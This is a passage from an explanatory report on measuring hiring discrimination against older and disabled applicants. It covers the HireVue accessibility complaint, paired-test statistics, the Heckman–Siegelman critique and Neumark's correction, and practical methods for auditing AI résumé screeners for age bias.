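If HireVue is right, the allegation about automated scoring fails. The complaint contains no measurement of HireVue's own speech recognition and no score for D.K. According to the complaint, she believed the feedback came from HireVue's automated analysis because of its return address and generic wording. But the allegation about captions does not depend on AI, because a recorded question without subtitles is just as inaccessible if a person later watches the answer.

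This part of the complaint also concerns a legal duty that correspondence tests do not usually examine. The ADA requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations, changes that allow a disabled person to take part in the hiring process or do the job. An employer can therefore break the law by treating everyone the same, for example by giving every applicant an uncaptioned interview.

The ACLU filed the complaint on March 19, 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It is a request for these agencies to act, not yet a lawsuit. Public Justice, which represents D.K., gives no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and neither agency appears to have announced a finding by early December 2026.

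### Forms, games and tests of emotion

Disabled applicants can face barriers before an employer receives their application. *Making the Cut When Applying for Jobs Online*, from a disability employment research centre at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU-RRTC), lists forms that are hard to navigate, time out, have poor contrast or give inconsistent instructions. A correspondence test does not capture how these problems affect a disabled applicant, because a researcher or a program fills in both forms.

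The best evidence on the tests that often follow a written application comes from *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 17 people with a range of disabilities tried up to eight simulated hiring assessments, including personality tests, timed games and a video interview with automatic analysis of facial expressions. Most of the blind and low-vision participants said that their screen readers, which turn the contents of a screen into speech or braille, could not interpret the assessments. Only two of the seven participants with vision disabilities could finish an arithmetic game in which sums appeared in different parts of the screen, and those two scored in the 1st and 3rd percentiles.

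These scores almost certainly reflect the game more than anyone's arithmetic. One blind participant managed to play another game, which involved inflating a virtual balloon, by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks. Few applicants would know how to do that, and it takes time. One of the two platforms offered 25% more time as its only accommodation, and the other offered no accommodation.

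The seven participants with cognitive disabilities had trouble with a long test of workplace judgement. One could not finish it and four scored in the bottom quarter, but the other two scored at the 67th and 72nd percentiles. An average for "cognitive disability" would hide this difference.

The study was designed to document people's experiences and is too small to estimate how often such tests exclude disabled applicants. The researchers used test-preparation websites and could not confirm that employers use identical versions. The study also had no comparison group of non-disabled participants, so the average score of 31 out of 100 among the 15 people who finished an emotion-recognition test may simply mean that the test is hard for everyone.

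In October 2026, the ACLU filed another complaint about an emotion test, asking California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, an assessment in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions (ACLU, 2026). The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may therefore screen out qualified autistic people. It also argues that an employer may not require what amounts to a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. Comparing résumés with and without a disclosed autism diagnosis would not detect this barrier, because it affects autistic applicants whether or not they disclose their autism.

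### How to test for a barrier

Testing an assessment usually requires disabled people to take it. A tester could first compare the skill of disabled and non-disabled participants on an accessible, untimed version. If the two groups do equally well on that version but differ on the timed game, the format is the likely cause. To test the effect of the time limit, the tester could randomly assign standard or extended time within each group. If extra time helps disabled participants much more than the others, scores under the standard limit probably depend on something besides the skill, such as the speed of a screen reader.

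Researchers can test speech recognition by having deaf and hearing speakers record the same answers. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If the automatic transcript of a 200-word answer has 70 wrong words, 20 missing and 10 added, the error rate is 50%. The applicant's score may not fall, because the errors may not affect the words that matter. The tester can measure the effect by running the scoring software twice on each recording, once with the automatic transcript and once with a transcript that a person has corrected. The applicant and the answer are identical, so any difference in score comes from the transcription. This test is about as close as an interview can come to a matched pair, but it normally requires the vendor's cooperation. It also requires many speakers, because deaf people's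 speech varies and a hundred recordings of one person reveal little about anyone else.

Refused accommodations are easier to test from outside. Researchers could send employers matched messages, one asking for captions and the other asking an ordinary question about the interview, and compare how often and how quickly each gets a useful answer. They would also have to open the interview and check that the captions are there, because an employer may promise captions and not provide them. According to the complaint, Intuit answered D.K.'s request by saying there would be subtitles, so a tester who only counted replies might have recorded a success.

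## From pairs of applications to an estimate of discrimination

Suppose researchers apply to 1,000 vacancies, each time with one younger and one older candidate. Sixty employers call only the younger candidate, 30 call only the older one, and the other 910 call both or neither. The callback gap is (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The researchers don't need to know how many of the 910 called both, because an employer that calls both adds one callback to each group's total and leaves the gap unchanged.

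### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

If age made no difference, an employer that called only one candidate would be equally likely to have called either. The 90 one-sided results would then resemble 90 tosses of a coin, with about 45 of each kind. McNemar's test, a common test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the actual split departs from that:

McNemar's statistic = (younger only − older only)² ÷ (younger only + older only) = 30² ÷ 90 = 10

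A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 60 to 30 about twice in a thousand experiments.

We can be much more confident that the gap exists than about its size. The gap's standard error is √(90 − 30² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000, or 0.94 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.85 points. According to the software guide *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, this simple formula performs poorly and "score" methods are more reliable. The choice of method matters little with 90 one-sided pairs but can change the conclusion when there are only ten.

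As in the restaurant example, pairs in which the employer called both candidates or neither do not show which group employers favour, so McNemar's test leaves them out. Their number still affects the size of the gap. If the same 60 and 30 had come from 10,000 pairs, McNemar's statistic would still be 10, but the gap would be only 0.3 percentage points.

This is easy to forget when most employers treat the two candidates alike. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reprinted the results of three American audits in which matched black and white testers applied for jobs in person. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the counts.

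| City | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white tester | Only the black tester | Gap | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 | 5.1 points | 3.6 |
| Washington | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 | 13.3 points | 17.1 |
| Denver | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 | −3.4 points | 1.3 |

Heckman emphasised that employers in Chicago and Denver treated the testers alike about 86% of the time, and wrote that "only a zealot can see evidence in these data of pervasive discrimination". But in most of those cases the employer hired neither tester. Heckman is right that the cities differ, and the Denver result leans against the white testers. In Washington, 60 employers hired just one of the two testers, and 46 of them chose the white one. That split is very unlikely to be chance if every audit is independent. However, the same two testers carried out up to 62 of the audits, so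 one tester's manner could have affected many results.

Researchers lose precision if they ignore the pairing. Suppose 100 of the 910 employers in the first example called both candidates, so the callback rates were 16% and 13%. Treating the two sets of applications as unrelated would give an interval for the difference of about −0.1 to 6.1 points, which includes zero. Much of the variation in callbacks arises because some employers are more likely than others to call anyone, and comparing applications within pairs removes that variation.

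In small experiments, the result can depend on which version of the McNemar test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with only eight one-sided pairs, split seven to one. The ordinary test gives p = 0.034, while the "exact" version, which textbooks traditionally recommend for small samples, gives p = 0.070. They found that the exact version is too cautious and misses real differences. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts the probability of the observed split at half weight and gives p = 0.039 here. Its false alarm rate stayed within the 5% limit in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. The choice could matter for experiments like the Belgian one of 2015, where some groups of candidates received fewer than a dozen invitations.

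### Percentage points and percentages can disagree

Employers can rank differently depending on whether a gap is measured in percentage points or in relative terms. In the American experiment by Neumark and colleagues, the callback gap between the youngest and oldest women was larger for retail jobs in percentage points (10.3 against 6.8), but larger for administrative jobs in relative terms (47% fewer callbacks against 36%).

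Both rankings are valid. The difference in percentage points is the number of callbacks an older woman loses per hundred applications, and the ratio shows how many times as many applications she must send to get the same number of callbacks. Ratios can also look very different depending on whether they compare acceptances or rejections. If a lenient AI screener passes 95% of younger applicants and 90% of older ones, the older group's pass rate is about 5% lower and its rejection rate is twice as high.

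Both measures depend on how many candidates succeed, which in turn depends on how demanding the employer is relative to the quality of the résumés. Heckman and the legal scholar Peter Siegelman showed in 1993 that this dependence can create a gap without any discrimination.

### The Heckman and Siegelman objection

A résumé leaves out much of what an employer cares about, such as reliability or how well someone works with others. Suppose an employer calls a candidate if the quality visible on the résumé plus the quality it omits exceeds a certain bar. The bar is the same for two groups, their résumés are equally good, and the omitted quality averages zero in both. It varies more in one group, with a standard deviation (its "spread") of 1.5 instead of 1. If omitted quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the callback rates are:

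| Résumé compared with the bar | Group with spread 1 | Group with spread 1.5 | Gap for the more varied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below | 2.3% | 9.1% | 7 points more |
| 1 unit below | 15.9% | 25.2% | 9 points more |
| Level with the bar | 50% | 50% | None |
| 1 unit above | 84.1% | 74.8% | 9 points fewer |
| 2 units above | 97.7% | 90.9% | 7 points fewer |

A candidate with a weak résumé needs unusually good omitted qualities to meet the hiring standard, and the more varied group has more people like that. A candidate with a strong résumé falls short only if those qualities are unusually bad, which is also more common in the more varied group. An experimenter who sends weak résumés will therefore appear to find discrimination against the less varied group, and one who sends strong résumés will appear to find it against the more varied group.

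A correspondence test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the employer sets the bar a quarter of a unit higher for the more varied group. With a résumé one unit below the ordinary bar, 20.2% of that group pass, compared with 15.9% of the other group, so the employer calls more of the group it discriminates against.

Omitted qualities can matter even when the employer sees only a résumé. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, points out that if employers all drew the same conclusions from the same résumé, they would all make the same decision. To get percentages like those in the table, employers must differ in how much they value the omitted qualities, or guess them with some error. The objection therefore depends on what employers believe about the spread of these qualities, whether or not they are right.

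### Why the objection matters for age

Older people probably differ from one another more than younger people do in ways that a résumé cannot show. Some people learn more from their jobs than others, and economists expect these differences to accumulate over the forty-plus years that a 65-year-old has worked, compared with about ten for a 30-year-old. Earnings do become more dispersed with age. If the résumés in an experiment are weaker than those employers usually receive, the greater spread would help the older candidates and hide some discrimination, but if the résumés are stronger, it would exaggerate the discrimination.

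Experimenters rarely know which of these applies, because they do not see the competing applications. Neumark also notes a tradeoff in how strong to make the résumés. Weak résumés draw few callbacks, which makes the results imprecise, but employers may reject very strong candidates as overqualified.

A similar problem could arise with disability. Employers often can't tell from a disclosed condition, such as a spinal cord injury, what its practical consequences will be, so they may see a wider range of possible outcomes for that candidate even if they expect the same performance on average.

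### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to deliberately vary the quality of the résumés. A listed qualification has less effect on the chance of selection for a group whose unlisted qualities vary more, so comparing its effect between groups shows how much that variation differs.

Suppose the younger candidates have the spread of 1 and the older ones the spread of 1.5. All their résumés start one unit below the bar. The experimenter then adds a qualification worth half a unit to a random half of them:

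| | Callbacks without it | Callbacks with it | Distance from the bar, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 15.9% | 30.9% | From −1 to −0.5 |
| Older | 25.2% | 36.9% | From −0.67 to −0.33 |

The last column uses the bell curve to convert each callback rate into a distance from the employer's bar, in standard deviations, as a probit model does. The qualification moved the younger candidates by 0.5 standard deviations and the older ones by 0.33. If it is worth the same for both, the older candidates' spread must be 0.5 ÷ 0.33, or 1.5 times as large. Multiplying their distances by 1.5 gives −1 and −0.5, the same as for the younger candidates. The employer used one bar for everyone, and the difference in callbacks came entirely from the spread.

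In a real experiment, a heteroskedastic probit ("heteroskedastic" means that the spread may differ between groups) estimates all of this at once:

probability of a callback = Φ((βX + γ·old − c) ÷ σ)

X is the visible quality, β is its value to the employer and c is the bar. "Old" is 1 for older candidates and 0 for younger ones, so γ is the penalty for being older. The spread σ is fixed at 1 for the younger group and estimated for the older one. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. An ordinary probit assumes that σ is 1 for both groups, so it attributes the whole gap to γ.

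The correction assumes that β is the same for both groups. If employers value a degree less because the candidate earned it forty years ago, the degree will have a smaller effect for older candidates, and the model will incorrectly treat this as a larger spread. Neumark and colleagues acknowledge that some qualifications may well have different value at different ages. Computer skills, for example, may reassure an employer about a 65-year-old but add little to what the employer already assumes about a 30-year-old.

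Researchers can test part of this assumption if the applications vary in several qualifications. If only the spread differs, each qualification's effect should be smaller by the same proportion in the older group. An overidentification test checks whether the proportions differ by more than chance would explain. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, because the same pattern would appear if employers discounted all of an older candidate's qualifications equally. The test is also easy to pass when the qualifications hardly affect callbacks, because the proportions are then estimated too imprecisely to detect differences between them.

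Neumark tested the method on simulated data with no discrimination and spreads of 1 and 1.5. An ordinary probit produced false gaps of up to about 10 percentage points in either direction, and the correction removed them. When a qualification was worth twice as much to one group, the corrected model still found no discrimination where there was none, but it exaggerated any real discrimination. Neumark adds that the consequences are less clear-cut when the bar is in a different place than in the simulation.

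Neumark also applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment on race. Better résumés had raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for candidates with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with black-sounding names. This pattern could reflect a larger spread among the black candidates, or employers giving them less credit for their qualifications. The correction raised the estimated penalty from about 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9, depending on the version of the model, but the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

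### What the correction changed for older men and women

Neumark and colleagues designed their American experiment to allow for this correction. Half the employers received applications from high-skilled candidates, each with five of seven advantages, such as a college degree, fluent Spanish, volunteer work or a résumé without typing errors. The table compares candidates aged 64 to 66 with those aged 29 to 31.

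| Job and sex of applicants | Ordinary estimate (points) | Corrected estimate (points) | Older group's spread (younger = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative, women | −6.7 | −5.4 (significant only at the 10% level) | 0.94 |
| Retail sales, women | −9.3 | −16.1 | 1.44 |
| Retail sales, men | −4.4 | −0.5 (not significant) | 0.84 |
| Security, men | −2.8 (not significant) | −5.8 (significant only at the 10% level) | 1.16 |
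| Janitor, men | −6.2 | −15.3 (significant only at the 10% level) | 1.66 |
| All applications | −6.2 | −8.0 | 1.09 |

After the correction, the evidence of discrimination against older women remains in both occupations studied for women, but the evidence for men is harder to interpret. Neumark, Burn and Button (2016), in *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, emphasise that their strongest evidence of discrimination against older men, which came from retail sales, disappears completely.

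That conclusion is a little too strong. The corrected estimate for male sales applicants has a 95% interval from about −8 to +7 points, which includes the original gap of 4.4 points. So the correction leaves the result uncertain, and it does not show that these employers treated older men fairly.

The retail estimates for both sexes also have a weaker basis than the others, because the method needs qualifications that affect callbacks, and the skills listed in retail applications had no statistically detectable effect. Apart from the revision for janitors, the two retail revisions are the largest among the jobs with clear ordinary estimates, but they deserve the least confidence. The result for women in administrative jobs is more convincing because the skills did affect callbacks there and the two estimates are similar.

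For janitors, the estimates depend on the career history shown on older candidates' résumés. When Neumark and colleagues limited the older group to candidates with a full career history, the ordinary estimate shrank to −3.2 points and the corrected one to −8.4, and neither was significant. The older group's estimated spread also fell from 1.66 to 1.33, which makes sense if employers have to guess more about a candidate whose résumé omits thirty years.

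*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) also applied the correction to earlier studies. Just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign, while the housing estimates held up. Some of the lost significance probably reflects the method's lower precision, so these results do not show that half of the original findings were wrong.

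### When software sets the bar

Much of the difficulty disappears when the tester is testing an AI screener instead of an employer and can see its raw scores. Suppose a screener gives both the younger and the older versions of a large set of résumés an average score of 60 out of 100, with a spread of 10 for the younger versions and 15 for the older ones. With a cutoff of 70, 15.9% of the younger versions and 25.2% of the older ones pass; with a cutoff of 50, 84.1% and 74.8% do. These percentages are the same as in the earlier example, but here the tester can calculate the gap at every cutoff, while a researcher testing employers sees the result at only one, unknown cutoff.

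The tester can also compare average scores directly, and a difference in spread does not bias that comparison. Neumark makes a similar point about studies of price quotes, where the outcome is an amount of money and is not subject to a threshold. But the average alone would be misleading here, because it would show no age difference even though an employer with a cutoff of 50 would reject noticeably more older candidates. A useful test therefore reports both the average difference and the gap in rejection rates at the cutoffs employers use.

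Neumark argues that a gap that comes only from the spread should not count as discrimination, partly because the law does not seem to treat assumptions about variability as discriminatory. This is debatable, because Neumark and colleagues quote guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission against hiring decisions based on "stereotypes and assumptions" about age, and a belief that older people are less predictable looks like such an assumption.

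Neumark also argues that such a gap is an artefact of the experiment. Experimenters send résumés from a narrow range of quality, whereas real applicants vary widely, so the gap may not occur in ordinary hiring. This argument is weaker for an AI screener, because a tester can score hundreds of résumés that cover the range an employer receives and apply the employer's actual cutoff. Any gap that remains would affect real applicants, whatever its cause.

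The cutoff can depend on who else applies. If a recruiter reads only the first 20 candidates on a ranked list, the cutoff is the 20th candidate's score, which rises when stronger people apply, so the tester needs to know about the rest of the applicant pool. Coarse ratings can also hide differences between candidates. A scale from 1 to 5 allows only four cutoffs that separate anyone, and candidates who would deserve more than a 5 all receive a 5.

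If the tester sees only who passed and who was rejected, the Heckman and Siegelman objection applies again. The tester cannot change the passing threshold but can still vary the résumés, and it may be practical to submit many more quality levels to software than an employer would tolerate. One option is to find, for each group, the quality level at which half the candidates pass. In the table of callback rates above, the spread makes no difference at that point. If older candidates need two more years of relevant experience than younger ones to have a 50% chance of passing, a difference in spread cannot explain the gap, provided that the omitted part of the score is symmetrically distributed around the same average in both groups.

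To interpret the two years as an age penalty, the tester still has to assume that the screener gives experience the same weight in both groups. That may be false if the software gives recent jobs more weight than old ones. The tester could reduce this problem by varying a qualification that is equally recent for both groups, such as a licence obtained last year.

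## How to run the test on an AI screener

Field experimenters can send each employer only a few applications. A tester with access to an AI screener can submit dozens of versions of one application within minutes, see a score for each, and have the same screener score both the younger and the older candidate. But the tester has to supply much of what a field experiment takes from real life, including the vacancy, the other applicants and often the question put to the screener.

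### Teaching applications in Texas

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues' experiment on teaching posts, described in the April 2024 working paper *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, is a good model for the procedure, although it tested race and gender instead of age. The researchers obtained 1,373 real applications from a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and transcribed the interviews with speech-recognition software.

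The researchers wrote eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). Each version had a new name that strongly signalled the applicant's gender and race, with matching pronouns and titles. Because a women's college or a historically Black college would also signal gender or race, they replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. They also removed remarks that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. The eight models in this first version of the study made about 51,000 assessments in total, more than the number of applications in the American field experiment on age.

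As a check, the researchers asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time, and most of the exceptions were weaker models that gave no usable answer.

The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates moderately higher than White ones. The researchers tried variations only on GPT-3.5, and the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow equal-opportunity guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Gaebler and colleagues suggest in the published article that post-training intended to correct bias may have caused the disparities. They could not test this because their experiment included no base models.

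Gaebler and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other jobs or applicants, and note that some other tests of language models found disparities in the opposite direction. They also describe a hypothetical screener that deletes names and pronouns before scoring. A test that varied only names and pronouns would correctly show that they had no effect, but the screener could still penalise applicants whose race or gender it inferred from the rest of the text. The researchers found that such inferences were often accurate.

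An age test that changes only the graduation year can also miss discrimination. A screener that hides graduation years would pass the test even if the screener inferred age from the date of a first job.

### Choosing the vacancy and the résumés

Real applications for a real vacancy, as in Texas, are the best starting point because they cover the range of quality that the screener will process. Field experimenters rarely know that range. However, real applications are hard to obtain and contain personal details that the tester must remove.

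The set should include borderline and unsuitable candidates. If a screener accepts everyone in the set, the callback gap is zero however the screener treats age. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argues that a test with only suitable candidates would also miss a screener that wrongly promotes unqualified members of a favoured group.

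Many testers have a language model write the résumés, which is cheap. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of 18 models in Singapore, used such résumés and acknowledges that they lack the full variability of human writing. A more serious problem is that AI screeners favour applications written by certain models.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidate-job pairings. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.53 points below it. Adding the CV reduced the largest average advantage to 0.12 points. Some evaluators still favoured their own letters, by up to 0.22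 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own.

These differences are small, but an age penalty may be small too. If one model writes the older candidates' applications and another writes the younger ones', the gap between the two groups partly reflects how the models' writing styles affect the screener's results. Using one model for both groups removes most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. Almost every model in the experiment wrote more readable letters for well-suited candidates than for less suited ones, so a model might also change its style for a 60-year-old. It is safer to write each résumé once and then edit only the lines that reveal age.

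Whatever the source of the résumés, the test doesn't involve a real vacancy, so the tester learns nothing about what a recruiter would do with the screener's score.

### Writing the careers and adding the signal

A tester has to invent a history for an older candidate's extra years, and an AI screener makes it practical to test several histories. The table shows how a tester might turn one invented clerk's résumé into five versions in 2026, all listing the same clerical job since 2011.

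| Version | Left school | Work listed before 2011 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 33 | 2011 | None | Baseline |
| Aged 33, different street address | 2011 | None | How much a meaningless edit changes the score |
| Aged 58, recent work only | 1986 | None | Age with equal listed experience |
| Aged 58, full career | 1986 | Clerk since 1986 | Age with typical experience |
| Aged 58, earlier career elsewhere | 1986 | Warehouse work | Age with equal clerical experience |

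An employer who received all five versions would notice the similarities, which is why the Belgian experimenters had to spread their three histories over different vacancies. A language model that receives each version in a new conversation has no record of the others, so the tester can compare all five for the same person and job. But no recruiter has judged whether the histories are believable. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked 15 specialists to review the job descriptions and résumés used in *Can AI Judge You?*, which would be sensible for an age test too.

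Changing the age in a real application takes more work than changing the name. In the Texas applications, a tester would have to change graduation years, job dates, and any interview passage that reveals the speaker's age, such as a memory of teaching in the 1990s. Moving every date back by 25 years would create new mistakes, such as a résumé listing software that did not yet exist. It may be easier to use only the résumés.

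Yashwant and colleagues automate this step. One model writes a neutral résumé, and further model calls add signals of age, disability or other characteristics while keeping the qualifications the same. The researchers check that the qualifications did not change by comparing how well the two versions match the job description. This check uses the same matching score the test uses to measure bias, so it cannot distinguish an accidental change in qualifications from a biased response to the signal. An independent check, such as having a person list the qualifications in each version, would avoid this problem.

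Their example also changes several characteristics at once. The version with the largest change in score describes an older woman with a disability, and the baseline describes a younger man without one, so the comparison cannot show which of the three differences mattered. A test for age discrimination needs at least one version that changes only age.

The next step is to ask the model, in separate calls, how old each candidate seems. Field experimenters cannot ask an employer this without revealing the experiment. The check is most useful when the signal is subtle, because a model that gives both versions of a résumé the same score may have missed the signal. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine models to infer candidates' ethnic background from activities and interests on a résumé. Every model was right every time when the cues were explicit, but accuracy ranged from 9%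 to 69% with the faintest cues.

Disclosing a disability makes a résumé longer, and a language model may react to the length alone. When Chen and Xiao had models choose between a résumé with an extra section and the same résumé without it, the models mostly chose the longer version, even when the section gave no hint of ethnic background. The neutral line in the other candidate's résumé should therefore be about as long as the disclosure and appear in the same place. Testers can easily test each condition separately and try the disclosure in both the cover letter and the résumé. But a model normally processes all the text it receives, so the test cannot measure how often a busy recruiter would overlook the disclosure.

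### Choosing the question and swapping the order

If the employer's prompt is known, the tester should use it. Otherwise the tester has to write one, and the results can depend on the wording. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), all four models became biased once the prompt resembled real hiring. Field experimenters don't have this problem, because the employer decides how to assess the candidates.

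The form of the screener's answer also affects what the test can detect. Roy and colleagues compared six forms, including yes-or-no decisions, rankings and scores from 0 to 100, and found that scores were the most sensitive to differences in qualifications. For a software engineering job, removing three required skills lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted both versions every time. A tester who recorded only yes-or-no decisions could therefore miss a 12-point age penalty.

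The tester cannot use one model's score cutoff for another. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no answers varied between 53 and 73.

Asking a model to choose between two candidates is riskier. Chen and Xiao found that without a tie option, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, below the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. The forced choices mostly reflected position effects and the extra text. A tie option is therefore essential unless the employer's own system forces a choice.

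The tester should also present every pair in both orders. If the model chooses the younger candidate both times, that is evidence of an age preference. If it chooses whoever comes first both times, the pair counts as a tie. Swapping the order prevents a position effect from favouring either group. But if the model almost always chooses the first candidate, age has little room to affect the result, so a small gap between the groups would be weak evidence that the model has no age preference. Scoring each candidate in a separate call avoids this problem.

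### How much repeated calls are worth

A model may score the same résumé differently each time. In preliminary runs, Gaebler and colleagues found that repeated ratings of one application varied by around half a point on their 1–5 scale. Averaging several calls reduces this noise, but the information gained grows much more slowly than the number of calls.

Suppose a tester scores 100 résumés 20 times each. That makes 2,000 scores, but most of the variation is between résumés, and the 20 scores for any one résumé are nearly the same. The correlation within a résumé measures this similarity: it is 0 if two scores for the same résumé are no more alike than scores for different résumés, and 1 if they are identical. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which leads to this formula:

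effective sample size = number of scores ÷ (1 + (calls per résumé − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.9, the 2,000 scores are equivalent to 2,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 110 independent ones. One call per résumé would have provided 100, and no number of additional calls could raise the total above 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111. Treating the scores as 2,000 independent observations would make the reported standard error about four times too small.

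*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between models' repeated judgments of whether answers to questions were correct. At those values, ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. The correlations for résumé ratings may be different.

The figure of 110 applies to the average score. Repetition can be more useful for measuring the age gap, because subtracting one version's score from the other's removes everything the two versions share. Suppose the true age penalty varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 1 point out of 100, and each call adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single difference between an older and a younger version then has a variance of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and repetition shrinks only the two 4s, which come from the noise.

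| Design | Calls for each age | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 résumés, one call per version | 100 | 0.30 points |
| 100 résumés, 20 calls per version | 2,000 | 0.12 points |
| 2,000 résumés, one call per version | 2,000 | 0.07 points |

In this example the 20 calls are well worth making, but spreading the same number of calls over more résumés would be better. With only 100 résumés, the standard error can never fall below 0.10 points, because the penalty differs between résumés. A small pilot with ten calls on each of 20 résumés would show roughly how much of the variation is noise, and therefore whether to add calls or résumés.

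More calls to one screener also don't show how other screeners behave. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that answers from one model are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. In that respect, 2,000 calls to one model are more like 2,000 applications to the same employer.

### Checking that the test can find a disparity

If a test finds no age gap, the screener may be fair or the test may be too weak. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a July preprint on racial and gender bias in three current models, argues that studies rarely check which. Its positive control confirmed that the models could distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. It also tried to provoke bias by making the candidates weaker, relaxing the prompt and adding the "culture fit" language that real employers use. Racial and gender bias remained very small, although the one open-weight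 model, whose files anyone can download, responded to a few explicit signals of minority status.

The preprint also shows how easily a test can produce a false age effect. The models favoured candidates who appeared more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the résumés were constructed. The modest effect that remained appeared when the prompt was casual.

A positive control based on quality is useful but not sufficient, because a test that easily distinguishes a strong candidate from a weak one might still be too small to detect a one-point age penalty. A planted disparity directly checks whether the test can detect a penalty of that size. There are two ways to create one.

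The tester can check the planned statistical analysis by scoring the younger résumés in two separate batches, labeling one batch "older" and subtracting one point from each of its scores. The analysis should report a gap of about one point. Over many repetitions, it should detect the gap nearly every time. Without the subtraction, it should report a significant gap only about one time in twenty. This check does not test whether the model detects the candidate's age.

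To check that too, the tester can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "score candidates slightly lower if they left school before 1990." If no gap appears, the software may have removed the date before the model received it, or the model may have refused to follow the instruction. The size of this planted disparity is less certain, since the model may lower the scores too much. The disparity from a blunt instruction may also be easier to detect than a bias that affects only some jobs. Still, a field experimenter could not run this check without asking an employer to discriminate.

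### Setting the analysis in advance

A field experiment takes months, so researchers cannot easily repeat it until they get the result they want. With a language model they can try another prompt in minutes, and *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that this makes false findings more likely. A tester who tries five prompts, four career histories and three forms of answer gets 60 results. Even if age has no effect on the screener's output, about three will be significant at the 5% level.

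Before the main run, the tester should write down the model version, the prompt, the main comparison, the cutoff and the smallest gap that would matter. Yashwant and colleagues also set their pass and fail thresholds beforehand and adjust for the number of comparisons. They warn against "threshold-shopping", or moving the thresholds until the system passes.

The plan should also specify how to analyse repeated calls without treating each one as a new applicant. A simple method is to average each version's scores, subtract one average from the other, and analyse one difference per original résumé. Gaebler and colleagues instead used a regression that accounted for the similarity between all versions of the same application.

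The tester also needs a rule for cases where the screener gives no usable answer. Most of the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested almost always gave a rating, but Mixtral 8x7B failed to do so in about a quarter of cases, and 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian candidates than for White ones. Those failures create a callback gap if the tester counts a missing rating as a rejection, but the gap disappears from the results if the tester leaves them out, even though a real applicant without a rating might never reach a recruiter. Reporting the result both ways shows how much it depends on that choice.

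## What tests of language models have found on age and disability

Most tests that send matched applications to language models have studied race and gender. The few that cover age or disability mostly find a penalty, though results vary widely between models. The two studies that compared base models with their post-trained versions found a larger penalty after post-training. Part of that increase is probably because a base model's choices hardly depend on the application.

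### Ten models before and after post-training

The main evidence on age comes from *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which tested ten open models from ten developers, each in a base and a post-trained version. Every prompt contained a vacancy and two short profiles, and the model had to choose which applicant the employer should interview. In one example, the City of Austin needs a director of project risk management. One applicant is a senior project engineer with a mechanical engineering degree from 1999, and the other is a chief engineer with a computer science degree from 1996. Each profile also lists five skills.

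The researchers wrote eight versions of one of the two profiles, covering every combination of two races, two genders and two age groups, and kept the competitor's profile the same. The name signalled race and gender, and the graduation year signalled age. Assuming graduation at 22, the younger versions were aged 22 to 35 and the older ones 45 to 58.

There were ten such contests for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each model judged every version of each contest 20 times, ten times with the profiles in each order. That makes 121,600 calls per model but only 760 different contests, so the researchers based their standard errors on the 760 contests.

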